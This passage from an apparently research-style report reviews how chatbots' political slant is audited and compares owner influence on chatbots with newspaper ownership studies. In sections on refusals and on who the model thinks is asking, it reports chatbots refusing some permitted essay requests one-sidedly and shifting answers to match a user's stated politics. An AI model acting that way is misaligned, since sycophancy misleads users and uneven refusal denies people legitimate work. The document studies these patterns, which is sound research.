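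An audit also needs politically charged questions. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 200 prompts, ranging from neutral to strongly partisan, from Reddit posts and had 7,434 Americans rate chatbots' answers. Answers to the charged prompts got lower ratings than answers to neutral prompts on the same issues. Many people ask angry questions about politics, and an audit that leaves out those questions will miss some of a chatbot's worst answers.

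### The app or the developer interface

Many auditors use a developer interface, which lets a program send prompts directly to the model. This method is cheap and easy to repeat, but it can leave out the system prompt that the company adds in its app. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested six models this way without a system prompt.

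This omission is serious for a study of owners because the system prompt is the easiest thing for an owner to change. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) quotes a passage from Grok's system prompt about subjective political questions that demand a certain format or a partisan answer. The passage allows Grok to ignore the demand and give a nonpartisan view instead. An auditor who asks Grok for a one-word answer could therefore get different behaviour with the passage than without it.

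A system prompt can greatly change a chatbot's measured political slant. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a 70-item political questionnaire, both with no persona and with each of 12 political personas written into the system prompt. The personas accounted for 88 percent of the variation in economic scores and 93 percent in social scores, while differences between models accounted for less than 3 percent. These figures partly reflect the design, since some personas were extreme, such as a revolutionary leftist. Bućan and colleagues also cite a study that kept the persona fixed and varied the questionnaire's wording, in which the model accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation. The share attributed to the model therefore depends on what else the auditor varies and how widely.

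The app is the better place to measure owner-driven slant because it includes everything the owner can change. Running the same prompts through the developer interface can give a rough idea of what the app adds, but the two may also run different versions of the model, or only one may search the web.

When a chatbot uses web search, its answer depends on what the web contains that day. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) gave five models with web search 36,300 invented voter profiles during Japan's 2026 lower house election. When a profile had left-leaning policy views, all five tended to recommend the Japanese Communist Party. This pattern could come from the models' training or from the pages they found, and asking again with search off would help show which. A test of what users see should have search on if the app has it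 on by default.

### Refusals and balanced answers

An auditor asks Cedar, an invented chatbot, for 100 essays defending left-wing positions and 100 defending the opposite, right-wing positions. Cedar writes 90 of the left-wing essays. It writes only 40 of the right-wing ones, mostly on the milder topics, and refuses the rest. Graders score each essay from 0 to 10 for how well it argues its side.

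| | Left-wing requests | Right-wing requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 100 |
| Essays written | 90 | 40 |
| Average score, leaving out refusals | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Average score, counting refusals as zero | 5.4 | 2.8 |

Cedar seems to favour the right by one point if the auditor leaves out the refusals, but it favours the left by 2.6 points if a refusal counts as zero. The right-wing average was high only because Cedar had refused the requests that were hardest to do well.

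Published audits handle missing answers differently. Bućan and colleagues record why each answer is missing and leave it out of the average. They don't count it as neutral, which is sensible, because a chatbot that refused every question would otherwise get a perfect neutrality score. Amayuelas and colleagues reran their analysis after dropping refusals in two ways. One dropped only the refusing model's results for the affected topic and language, and the other dropped every model's results for that topic and language. The stricter rule keeps the comparison between models fair but discards the evidence that one of them refused.

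The rule for handling refusals made little difference in either study, because only about 1 percent of answers were refusals. When refusals are common or fall mainly on one side, no single rule is safe, and the auditor should report each side's refusal rate next to the average.

An average slant score can be the same for balanced answers and for one-sided answers that cancel out. A chatbot that gives both sides on all 100 questions averages zero, and so does one that gives only the left's case on 50 and only the right's on the other 50. Reporting the shares of left-only, right-only and two-sided answers shows the difference.

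### Four instruments

Once the answers exist, the auditor needs a way to score them. Published audits mostly use one of four.

| Instrument | What the chatbot produces | What counts as the middle | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political questionnaire | A choice between fixed options | The quiz's own zero, or equal distance from each party's voters | Forces a choice that an ordinary answer might avoid |
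| Writing task scored for stance | An essay, explanation or piece of advice | Whatever the grader considers balanced | The grader's own lean |
| Phrase or classifier score | Any long text | The midpoint between the parties' language | Quotations, negation and choice of topic |
| User judgments | An ordinary answer | An answer that respondents call unslanted | Respondents' own opinions, and cost |

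The most common questionnaire is the Political Compass, a list of 62 statements to agree or disagree with. Törnberg and Schimmel classified 36 of the statements as right-wing and 20 as left-wing. A model that tends to agree with whatever it is shown would therefore score on the right. All six of their models still scored on the left, so the imbalance can't explain that result.

They also used 1,540 questions that the Pew Research Center had put to Americans. These provide a better benchmark because the answers of actual Democrats and Republicans are known. For each question, they measured how much of the model's distribution of answers would have to move, and how far along the scale, to match each party's. On a yes-or-no question, this is the difference between the shares answering yes. If 80 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans say yes, a model that always says yes is 0.2 away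 from Democrats and 0.7 away from Republicans. Each model was closer to Democrats on between 57 and 63 percent of the questions.

Writing tasks come closer to ordinary use, but the answers have to be graded, and auditors usually use another language model to do it. Khetan and Khetan put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios, such as a dispute over a city's decision to protect illegal immigrants from deportation. Three judge models scored the answers from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Seven models averaged between 25 and 39. Grok averaged −8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that this average could not be distinguished from zero.

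Before the main test, Khetan and Khetan gave the judges an answer written to be balanced, and the judges scored it at +15.5. Measured from there, Claude's average of 25 is only about 9 points to the left, and Grok's is about 23 points to the right. One sample answer is weak evidence for moving the zero, but it shows that a model judge's zero needs checking. Overall scores can also vary from judge to judge. When Amayuelas and colleagues had three models grade the same pairs of essays for and against a position, the share graded even-handed ranged from 86 to 97 percent. Gender, immigration and climate change scored worst with all three models.

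The phrase scores used to measure slant in newspapers can be applied directly to chatbots. Manhattan Institute's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* compares the language of AI systems with that of Republicans and Democrats in Congress, and separately uses a language model to label AI-written policy recommendations as left, centrist or right. Phrase counts will be unreliable for a chatbot that carefully reports both sides' slogans, so they are a poor choice as the only measure. They are useful for research on owners because they can put chatbots and newspapers on the same scale.

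### What 10,007 Americans saw

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked 24 models from eight companies questions on 30 political topics, then had Americans score the answers, which were shown in pairs without the models' names. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 judgments.

Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Democrats saw a left-wing slant in the models of seven of the eight companies, and Republicans saw a stronger one in all eight. Because Democrats mostly agreed, the result is hard to dismiss as Republican grievance.

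OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. Musk's xAI came second among respondents of both parties. On average, respondents rated Google's and DeepSeek's models so close to neutral that the difference could be chance. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* reports that one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro leaned towards Democrats on six topics and towards Republicans on three, and had no slant on 21.

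One question was whether to keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote that abolishing it "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable". The answer didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and respondents placed it on the left. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that an answer from Amazon's Nova scored fairly far to the right. A Google model gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states disagree, and respondents saw its answer as neutral.

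The researchers also told the models to be neutral and collected new answers, which contained more words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides". Respondents saw less slant in these answers, with the largest change among Republicans, and rated them as higher quality. They also trusted the answers more and said they were more likely to use the model, although Republicans' interest rose only modestly.

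If a short instruction to answer neutrally makes a chatbot's answers more popular, a neutral owner, who cares only about the business, has a reason to add it. But neutral answers might lose their appeal once users have read many that call an issue complex.

Perceived slant also differs from inaccuracy. As Harrison notes, Hall accepts that a correct answer can still seem slanted, and that some facts and principles may matter more than how users perceive them. The 30 topics are mostly about values, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

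The method is too expensive to repeat often, and language models can't yet replace the respondents. Grimmer told Fox Business that models can write more neutral answers on request but can't assess bias the way people do. Hall criticizes OpenAI and Anthropic for using their own models as graders in published studies of those models' politics. He compares this to letting students grade their own exams.

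Stray and colleagues instead asked people whether they approved of an answer. They divided respondents by their position on each of 20 issues, such as whether abortion should be legal. Scores ran from 0 for strong disapproval to 1 for strong approval.

| Answers | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 |
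| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT 5.4, told to give one paragraph to each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Grok's gap of 0.01 is as small as that of the deliberately balanced answers, but both sides liked Grok's answers less. The gap also varied widely by issue. Liberals preferred Grok's answers on abortion and affirmative action, while conservatives preferred them on deportation and taxing the wealthy. These differences offset each other in the average, so an auditor who reported only the average would have called Grok neutral.

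Grok looked strongly left-wing to the respondents in 2025, so it may have moved to the right by 2026. But Stray and colleagues also used a newer version, different prompts and a different question, and any of those could explain the difference. Approval can also reflect what people think of the issue more than what they think of the answer. One respondent disliked a balanced answer on school vouchers because they thought the issue had only one side.

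### The *Washington Post* test

In June 2026, the *Washington Post* published a much simpler test of six chatbots. The newspaper asked each chatbot 30 political questions and sorted the answers by whether they gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* summarises the results.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80 percent of the time, supporting, for example, higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer health system. It gave only right-leaning arguments once. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments 70 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 43 percent and Grok 4.3 40 percent. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave left-leaning ones more often. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides' arguments 93 percent of the time and only left-leaning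 arguments the other 7 percent.

With 30 questions, each answer accounts for 3.3 percentage points. Claude and Grok differ by one answer, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini differ by 22, which can't plausibly be chance. The Decoder also points out that Grok gave an exclusively right-leaning answer on transgender rights, in line with Musk's public position. It takes this as a sign that someone intervened, but one answer is weak evidence for that.

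The test conditions were odd. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes the *Post*'s instructions to the models, which were to write no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade level, avoid the first person, leave out details of the prompt and not give "the essay" a title. It is hard to make the case for and against a wealth tax in 30 words. The replication got results similar to the *Post*'s with the same instructions, then removed the instructions in stages.

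| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No instructions, no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

A question counted as fringe unless at least 30 percent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This rule removed, for example, the question of whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. Most Republicans would say no, so a chatbot's saying no is little evidence that it sides with Democrats.

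Removing these questions makes sense when the benchmark is the American public, but less so in a study of owners. An owner may hold views that few voters share, and his influence would be easiest to see in the chatbot's answers to questions about those views. It is better to keep such questions and report them separately.

The replication also graded the answers more strictly. Even without the instructions and the fringe questions, 73 percent of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, although only 21 percent failed to give right-leaning arguments serious consideration. For Claude, 30 percent showed a leftward preference. So an answer can mention both sides, favor one, and still count as balanced under the *Post*'s categories. The graders were models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The OpenAI grader had matched 178 of 180 of the *Post*'s labels, but those labels were based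 on which arguments an answer contained, which is easier to judge than which side it preferred.

GPT-5.5's share of one-sided answers fell by about four-fifths from the top row of the table to the bottom, but stayed above Claude's in every row. The *Post*'s percentages are therefore a poor guide to what users normally see, but its ranking of these two models looks sound.

### Who the model thinks is asking

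Chatbots adjust to their users, including auditors. In April 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel gave six models the 500 Pew questions that divided Democrats and Republicans most. They asked each question with no introduction, then with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", and then with the same sentence with "progressive Democrat" in place of "conservative Republican".

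With no introduction, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' on 70 to 77 percent of the questions, depending on the model. For the self-described Republican, this fell to between 14 and 43 percent, so every model now answered more like a Republican. For the progressive Democrat, it rose to between 85 and 93 percent. The average change in distance from each party's answers was 0.081 for the shift to the right and 0.010, about an eighth as large, for the shift to the left.

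Törnberg and Schimmel think the models were already treating the anonymous questioner as someone who wanted a left-leaning answer. They asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear on the 30 most divisive questions. The models picked the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time for the anonymous questioner, compared with 87 percent for the progressive and 19 percent for the conservative. When asked to describe the anonymous questioner, the models nearly always named a researcher, a pollster or an academic, and often gave the multiple-choice format as the reason. Chalkidis similarly found that language models were better than people at picking out writing prompts that came from templates.

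There is reason to doubt that this explains most of the left-wing lean. Törnberg and Schimmel also tried introductions from an ordinary American, a retiree and a student doing civics homework. If the models lean left mainly to please an imagined academic, the retiree should have got noticeably more conservative answers. On the 30 most divisive questions, the retiree and the ordinary American moved the answers to the right by about 0.03, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. The student hardly moved them at all. But the retiree and the ordinary American said they were answering a survey, so those prompts still looked like a test.

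Some of the models may also have treated "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably accounts for part of the shift. They argue that it isn't the whole explanation because the models that started furthest left moved furthest right (the correlation was 0.80). But there were only six models, and the shift is calculated from the starting score, so some correlation would appear anyway.

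Even if the baseline lean is mostly real, a single score for an anonymous questioner doesn't describe what conservatives get from these products. It can also make comparisons of owners misleading, because two chatbots could have the same score even if one agrees with everybody and the other accommodates only one side, as Grok did on abortion in Timoneda's experiment with randomly assigned user politics. An auditor has to vary the questioner's politics to see the difference.

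### Language and the choice of questionnaire

Levy Yeyati and colleagues compared both the ranking of the models and their individual scores across English, Spanish and French. On the Political Compass's economic scale, which runs from −10 (left) to 10 (right), the old model GPT-3.5 scored −5.7 in English and −0.9 in French. GPT-5.2 moved left instead, from −5.7 in English to −7.4 in French. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 stayed between −6.3 and −6.0 in all three languages. No single correction for French would therefore work for every model.

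The official translations might have caused the shifts between languages, so the researchers had a translation program produce new ones. Of the 13 clearest shifts, 12 remained, in the same direction. The researchers then reworded the questionnaires by translating them into German and back, and GPT-3.5's 2.1-point shift to the right in Spanish disappeared. Rewording the English version alone moved four of the five models to the right on economics by between 0.9 and 2.5 points, as much as many of the differences between languages. On a second political quiz, from the website IDRlabs, scores still varied by language, but often for different models or in different directions.

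Amayuelas and colleagues found a more regular pattern. After setting aside the variation among prompts within each combination, they attributed 62 percent of the remaining variation to language and 12 percent to the model. Nearly all of the language effect depended on the topic, so a language that moved the neutral passages one way on gender could move them the other way on democracy. But the models followed similar patterns, and the average of ten models predicted the pattern of the eleventh with a correlation of 0.61.

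The two studies may disagree about whether models shift together because they measured different things. One used a questionnaire, which forces a choice. Amayuelas and colleagues placed neutral passages on a scale between the same model's arguments for and against, and that scale has no political left or right. They also gave every model the same translated prompts, so an awkward translation would have affected all of them and made the pattern look more universal than it is. If the models do share part of the language effect, comparing two chatbots in the same language and on the same topic will cancel that part.

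### A minimum specification

The following is roughly the minimum needed to compare chatbots with different owners, or the same chatbot at different dates.

1. Test the app that people use, with its normal search setting, and start a new conversation for each prompt. Record the date, the model version and the system prompt if it is public. Run the same prompts through the developer interface if possible.
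2. Choose the topics before seeing any answers and use the same ones every time. Report each topic separately, and keep fringe questions in their own group.
3. Write at least ten prompts per topic in the style of real users, with equal numbers that lean left and right. Averages over ten wordings were fairly reliable for Amayuelas and colleagues. Ask each prompt at least twice.
4. Ask everything as an anonymous user, as a left-wing user and as a right-wing user, and report the three scores separately.
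5. Report each language separately and publish the exact wording.
6. Report the shares of left-only, right-only, two-sided and refused answers, and give the refusal rate for left-leaning and right-leaning requests. State how the average treats refusals.
7. Score the answers with two instruments. If one is a language model, test it on answers written to be balanced, and have people from both parties rate a sample without knowing which chatbot wrote it.
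8. Keep all the answers. When the judge model changes, score the old answers again with the new judge, or the change of judge will look like a change in the chatbot.
9. Test several companies' chatbots in the same week with the same prompts, so that a change in the news affects all of them.

With 20 topics, this comes to 1,200 answers per chatbot in each language. The *Post* used 30.

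## How much of newspaper slant owners explain, and the same calculation for chatbots

American regulators restrict media ownership partly because they assume that different owners will give the public different views. Gentzkow and Shapiro tested this assumption on 429 daily newspapers, using the slant scores they had built from congressional phrases. They estimated that, among papers in the same state, readers' politics accounted for about 22 percent of the variation in slant and owners for about 4 percent.

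The same method is much harder to apply to chatbots. It needs many owners, with several papers each, in towns with different politics.

### A model of readers and publishers

In the model, a household's benefit from reading a newspaper is

u = ū − γ(y − ideal)² + ε.

Here y is the paper's slant, and "ideal" is the slant people in the household's zip code prefer, which rises with the share of Republicans there. The term ū covers everything else people in the area like about the paper, such as its sports pages, and ε is the household's own taste. The household reads the paper if u is at least zero.

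The number γ measures how much a paper puts readers off when its slant differs from the one they prefer. The model squares this difference, so doubling it quadruples the penalty, and the penalty for a small difference is close to zero.

Every copy earns the publisher the same margin, so the most profitable slant is the one that sells the most copies. The slant the publisher actually chooses is

y = ρ₀ + ρ₁ × ideal + μ,

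where "ideal" now means the best-selling slant for the paper as a whole and μ is the owner's ideology, which is the same for every paper the owner has. A publisher who cared only about profit would have ρ₀ = 0, ρ₁ = 1 and μ = 0. If ρ₁ is 1 but ρ₀ is not zero, something is pushing all newspapers in the same direction, such as the politics of journalists across the country.

### Telling readers' influence from owners' influence

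A newspaper prints the same stories for its whole market, so Gentzkow and Shapiro could hold a paper's slant fixed and look at which zip codes bought more copies. They had circulation data for 290 papers and measured each zip code's politics by the share of its political donors who gave to Republicans. Right-leaning papers sold relatively better in Republican zip codes, and left-leaning papers in Democratic ones. They compared only zip codes within the same paper's market, so a paper's general popularity could not affect the result.

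The next step was to test whether publishers respond to this demand. The local paper's score was about 0.015 further right where George W. Bush's share of the 2004 vote was 10 percentage points higher. That difference is a little over a third of the scores' standard deviation, which is about 0.04.

The causation could also run the other way, since a conservative newspaper might make its town more Republican. Gentzkow and Shapiro addressed this by using church attendance as an instrument, meaning a variable that shifts readers' politics but is unlikely to be affected by the newspaper's slant. They predicted each market's Republican vote from how many people there said in surveys between 1972 and 1998 that they went to church at least monthly. They then related slant to the predicted vote instead of the actual one. The estimate rose only slightly, from 0.146 to 0.161 per unit of vote share,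 but became much less precise.

The instrument is valid only if churchgoing affects the news through readers' politics alone, which may not be exactly true. A newspaper in a religious town might cover embryonic stem cells because its readers care about the ethics, and "embryonic stem cell" is one of the most Republican phrases in the index.

To estimate how much owners affect slant, Gentzkow and Shapiro compared newspapers with the same owner. Suppose a chain has one paper in Ohio and another in Florida, and the model predicts each paper's slant from its state and its market's vote. If both papers are further right than predicted by a similar amount, their shared owner is a likely reason. If one is further right and the other further left, the cause is probably local or noise. A random-effects model makes this comparison for all owners at once. It treats each owner's effect, μ, as a draw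 from a bell curve and estimates how wide the curve is.

The adjustment for states matters because chains tend to buy papers near each other, and neighbouring papers share regional expressions and news. Without it, the estimate of owners' influence would include similarities that come from geography. The method therefore relies on owners with papers in different states, such as the New York Times Company, which owned papers in Sarasota, Florida, and Spartanburg, South Carolina.

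### What the newspapers showed

Before any adjustment, the correlation between a newspaper's slant and the average slant of its owner's other papers was 0.29. After Gentzkow and Shapiro removed the effects of the local vote and the state, the correlation fell to 0.09, which could easily be due to chance.

In the random-effects model, owners accounted for 3.8 percent of the within-state variance in slant (standard error 4.6 points), so their true share could be anywhere from zero to about 13 percent. Readers accounted for 22.3 percent (standard error 4.1 points), and the gap between the two shares is too large to plausibly be due to chance. An owner one standard deviation more conservative than average moved a paper's slant about as much as an extra 3.6 percentage points of Bush's vote share in its market.

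The owners' small share would be misleading if nearly all owners leaned the same way, because variance measures only differences between them. One check is to compare the average paper's slant, 0.473, with the slant that would have earned it the most money, 0.460. The average paper was slightly to the right of that level, by about a third of a standard deviation. That gap includes any pressure from politicians and journalists as well as owners.

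Gentzkow and Shapiro also checked whether papers whose owners gave more to Republicans slanted further right. The correlation between slant and the Republican share of donations was 0.01 for corporate donations, −0.04 for executives of newspaper groups and 0.29 for executives of independent papers. None was statistically significant, but this is fairly weak evidence against a link. A correlation of 0.29 with the reported p-value of 0.34 implies only about 13 data points, and with so few, a correlation would have to reach about 0.55 to be significant.

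Publishers had a financial reason to follow their readers. According to the model, moving one standard deviation away from the most profitable slant would cost the average paper about 18 percent of its variable profit. The standard error is about 10 points, so the true cost could be close to zero or twice as high. The loss grows with the square of the distance, so moving half as far would cost only about 5 percent, which makes a small tilt cheap for an owner.

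Newspapers might also match their towns' politics because local journalists share those politics, regardless of what readers want. Gentzkow and Shapiro doubt that this explains much. They estimate that reporters' and editors' pay is about 10 percent of a typical paper's variable profit. A publisher facing an 18 percent loss of that profit would therefore do better to hire from elsewhere, unless suitable staff cost 180 percent more. Stories from papers' Washington bureaus, whose staff live in Washington, also followed politics back home about as closely as the rest of the paper did, although many papers have no Washington bureau.

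### Correcting for noise

These percentages are shares of *measured* slant, and Gentzkow and Shapiro's check on members of Congress suggests that about 63 percent of the variation in the scores is noise. Noise in newspaper scores cannot follow readers or owners in any consistent way, so it makes both shares look too small. If newspapers have the same proportion of noise, then

share of true slant = share of measured slant / (1 − 0.63).

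| Source of variation within a state | Share of measured slant | Share of true slant (rough calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' politics | 22% | 60% |
| Owners | 4% | 10% |
| Other real causes | 11% | 30% |
| Noise | 63% | – |

At the top of the margin of error, owners would account for about 35 percent of true slant. The calculation is rough because the 63 percent noise estimate comes from politicians across the whole country, while the shares describe newspapers within a state. The circulation data offer some support for it, since noise of 63 percent should make the estimated effect of slant on sales about 2.7 times too small, and correcting for noise increased the estimate 2.6 times. The correction leaves the readers' share at about six times the owners' share.

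Gentzkow and Shapiro give three caveats. Their index averages a year of coverage across many topics, so owners may still strongly influence coverage of subjects that affect their interests. They cite evidence that newspapers covered the 1996 Telecommunications Act more favorably when their parent companies stood to gain from it. The results may also not apply in countries with less press freedom or more state ownership, and they mention Silvio Berlusconi's influence on the Italian media. Finally, even if owners contribute little to the variety of news, the market may not provide enough variety, since nearly every local newspaper market in the United States is a monopoly.

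A variance share is also a poor measure of how much an owner *could* change a paper's slant. If every paper belonged to a chain run purely for profit, owners would explain almost none of the variation, even though any of them could order a change. Studies of individual takeovers have found larger owner effects.

### Trying the same calculation on chatbots

The closest published calculation for chatbots is by Amayuelas and colleagues, who found that the choice of model accounted for 12 percent of the variation that remained after averaging over prompt wordings.

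The owners' share could be higher than 12 percent, even though differences between models include everything about the companies that made them. Each model is scored on a scale between its own arguments for and against a position, so if an owner moved those arguments and the neutral passages to the right together, the score would not change. The percentage also depends on what else a study varies.

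There are also very few owners. Suppose a researcher measured eight companies' chatbots perfectly and estimated the variance of owners' effects. If those effects follow a bell curve, the true variance could still be anywhere from 0.4 to 4 times the estimate. Collecting more answers from the same eight chatbots would not narrow that range.

Each chatbot owner also has its own training data, staff and legal obligations. A newspaper chain has different reporters in each town, so what its papers have in common is likely to come from the owner. A company's chatbots may share training text, raters and written rules, and their similarities could come from any of these. A shared slant in two OpenAI models is therefore much weaker evidence of an owner's influence than a shared slant in two papers that the same chain owns in distant towns.

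Chatbots don't have local markets either. Language is probably the best substitute, since one company serves Spanish, French and English speakers whose politics differ. A researcher could test whether answers in each language follow the opinions of its speakers, then estimate μ as the deviation that one company's chatbot shows in every language. This could work if an owner's changes carry over between languages, and there is some evidence that they do. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained models on political preferences in English only, and the models' answers shifted by almost the same amount in five languages.

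However, the training text also changes with the language. If a chatbot's Spanish answers match Spanish speakers' opinions, the company may be catering to its users, or the model may have learned from what Spanish speakers write. Levy Yeyati and colleagues use Gentzkow and Shapiro's distinction between supply and demand, but say their data cannot separate the two. Chatbots may not match their users' cultures very well anyway. Amayuelas and colleagues tested whether differences in answers between languages followed known differences in cultural values, and found that the match was no better than chance.

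Another option is to compare a company's app with its developer interface. But a neutral owner would use a system prompt too, and the comparison misses anything the owner changed during training.

The hardest problem may be that a chatbot doesn't have one slant for all its users. Soares, de Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, asked 21 models how much they agreed with each statement in 56 opposing pairs about Brazilian politics. The system prompt described the user as left-wing, as right-wing or not at all. Every model shifted towards the user's side, often by more than the models differed from one another when the prompt didn't describe the user. With a right-wing user, most models went from favouring left-wing statements to favouring right-wing ones.

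The models also differed a lot in how far they shifted. Grok 4.1 Fast and one of Google's small models moved a long way, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed fairly close to its starting point. Some models may have treated the description of the user as an instruction. Language models also wrote the statements, so one side's statements may be easier to agree with than the other's. But the results suggest that an owner can influence both a chatbot's default position and how far it moves towards each kind of user. The newspaper equation can represent only the default position.

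### Do chatbots reflect their creators?

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, come closest to comparing chatbots across owners. In November and December 2024, they asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as politicians and activists, without mentioning any interest in politics. In a new conversation, they then asked the same model to rate how positively each description portrayed the person, on a five-point scale. They did this in whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported.

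To compare the models, they tagged each person with political ideas, such as support for environmentalism or for nationalising industry, and averaged the ratings for each of 61 tags. The largest difference among the models and languages, from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounted for 55 percent of the variation. Western models were relatively positive about people associated with equality, minority groups and human rights. American models prompted in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favourably than Chinese models prompted in Chinese did. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

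Models from the same country also differed. Among American models, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to people with progressive values, while Grok was relatively favourable to people associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were similar to Grok, and Meta's were similar to Gemini. If owners' politics explained these differences, it would be odd for Grok to resemble OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The tests also predate xAI's 2025 changes to Grok's instructions, so they don't measure the effects of those changes.

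"Creator" in this study covers much more than the owner. Buyl and colleagues point out that the region where a company is based affects its training data, the languages it supports and the laws it must follow. YandexGPT, for example, supports only Russian and English, so Russian text may have influenced it more than it would a model trained for many languages. A neutral owner of the same Russian company would have inherited much of the resulting slant. Slant that a government ordered would count as owner-driven, but the study cannot separate the effects of such orders from those of Russian or Chinese text. Buyl and colleagues say they did not try to identify causes.

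Alibaba and Baidu operate under the same government, but their models differed. Alibaba's was more favourable to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's was more favourable to those associated with central planning. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu builds for Chinese users and Alibaba wants to compete internationally. If so, the difference comes from audience demand and may have nothing to do with the owners' opinions.

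Two features of the method also make the title hard to take literally. Each model rated its own descriptions, so two models could write the same text and get different scores. Using one judge for all the descriptions would fix this. Buyl and colleagues also had no separate measure of what the creators believe, not even a crude one like the donations Gentzkow and Shapiro used. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, that the models align with what people commonly perceive to be their creators' views, and that the effects may be fairly small in isolation.

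In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) found almost no sign of such differences. He gave 66 models from five countries a questionnaire on policies such as a national minimum wage and compared their answers with those of Swiss parliamentary candidates. All the models were close together on the centre-left, and a model's country of origin did not predict its position. The leading models of different families gave more similar answers than members of the same Swiss party did.

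Both studies may be right, because they covered different topics. A company in Beijing has little reason to care about the Swiss minimum wage but strong reasons to be careful about Chinese dissidents. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek consistently supported the Chinese government's positions, while the other eight models mostly opposed them. This fits Gentzkow and Shapiro's caveat that owners may matter most on a few subjects, an effect that a broad average would hide.

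Barmettler also asked nine models about 48 real Swiss referendums, using the government's official summaries. Grok answered yes to only three. It rejected 91 percent of the proposals where yes was the progressive answer and 94 percent of those where yes was the conservative answer. Chatbots from different companies can therefore behave very differently without differing in left-right slant, and a calculation of how much slant owners explain should not count such differences as political.

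### Would users hold an owner back?

A publisher who moved far from readers' politics lost sales. A chatbot owner may have more freedom, because people use chatbots for many things besides politics. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's answers on immigration may keep using it to write code. In the newspaper model's terms, ū is large and γ may be small.

A chatbot can also agree with each user while leaning slightly in the owner's direction. Suppose users' preferred slants average zero and have a variance of V. A neutral chatbot that gives everyone the same answer has an average squared mismatch of V. A chatbot that adapts fully to each user, but whose owner adds a tilt of *a* to every answer, has an average squared mismatch of *a*². An owner could therefore add a noticeable tilt and still match users more closely on average than the neutral chatbot does, as long as *a* is smaller than the standard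 deviation of users' preferred slants.

If the neutral rival also adapts, the tilt becomes a disadvantage again. The argument also assumes that people want a chatbot to agree with them, but Americans in surveys have rated answers more highly when they saw less slant in them.

Competition could restrain chatbot owners more than it restrained publishers. Few of the newspapers Gentzkow and Shapiro studied had a rival in the same city, while a chatbot user can switch to another company's product in a minute. But a small tilt in answers that mostly agree with the user would be especially hard to notice.

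An experiment could estimate the cost to an owner. A company could randomly give some users a slightly more partisan system prompt, then compare how many people in each group were still using and paying for the chatbot a few months later. That would give a chatbot version of the 18 percent figure. An outside researcher could pay people to use differently slanted versions, although they may tolerate more slant than ordinary customers would.

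Whether a chatbot's slant comes from its owner or its users affects what regulators should do. De Bie told Dolan that governments should prevent AI monopolies, much as democracies protect a free press, rather than force chatbots to be neutral. Preventing monopolies would produce a range of views if companies' own politics shape their chatbots. But if companies mostly follow their users, as newspapers seem to have done, more companies might add little variety.

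## What happened to news content after a change of owner

Gentzkow and Shapiro compared newspapers with different owners during a single year, so their comparison can't show what a particular owner does after taking over. Comparing coverage before and after a sale can show this. If a television station's coverage moves right soon after a conservative company buys it, and its audience hasn't changed, the buyer is a likely cause.

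Coverage also changes with events in the news. A station that changes owners just before an election will cover more national politics whoever owns it, so researchers compare it with stations that kept their owners.

### Difference-in-differences

Suppose a company buys a local station in September. The table gives invented figures for the share of newscasts spent on national politics.

| | Before the sale | After the sale | Change |
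|---|---|---|---|
| Station that changed hands | 12% | 17% | +5 |
| Other stations in the same city | 11% | 13% | +2 |
| Gap between them | 1 | 4 | +3 |

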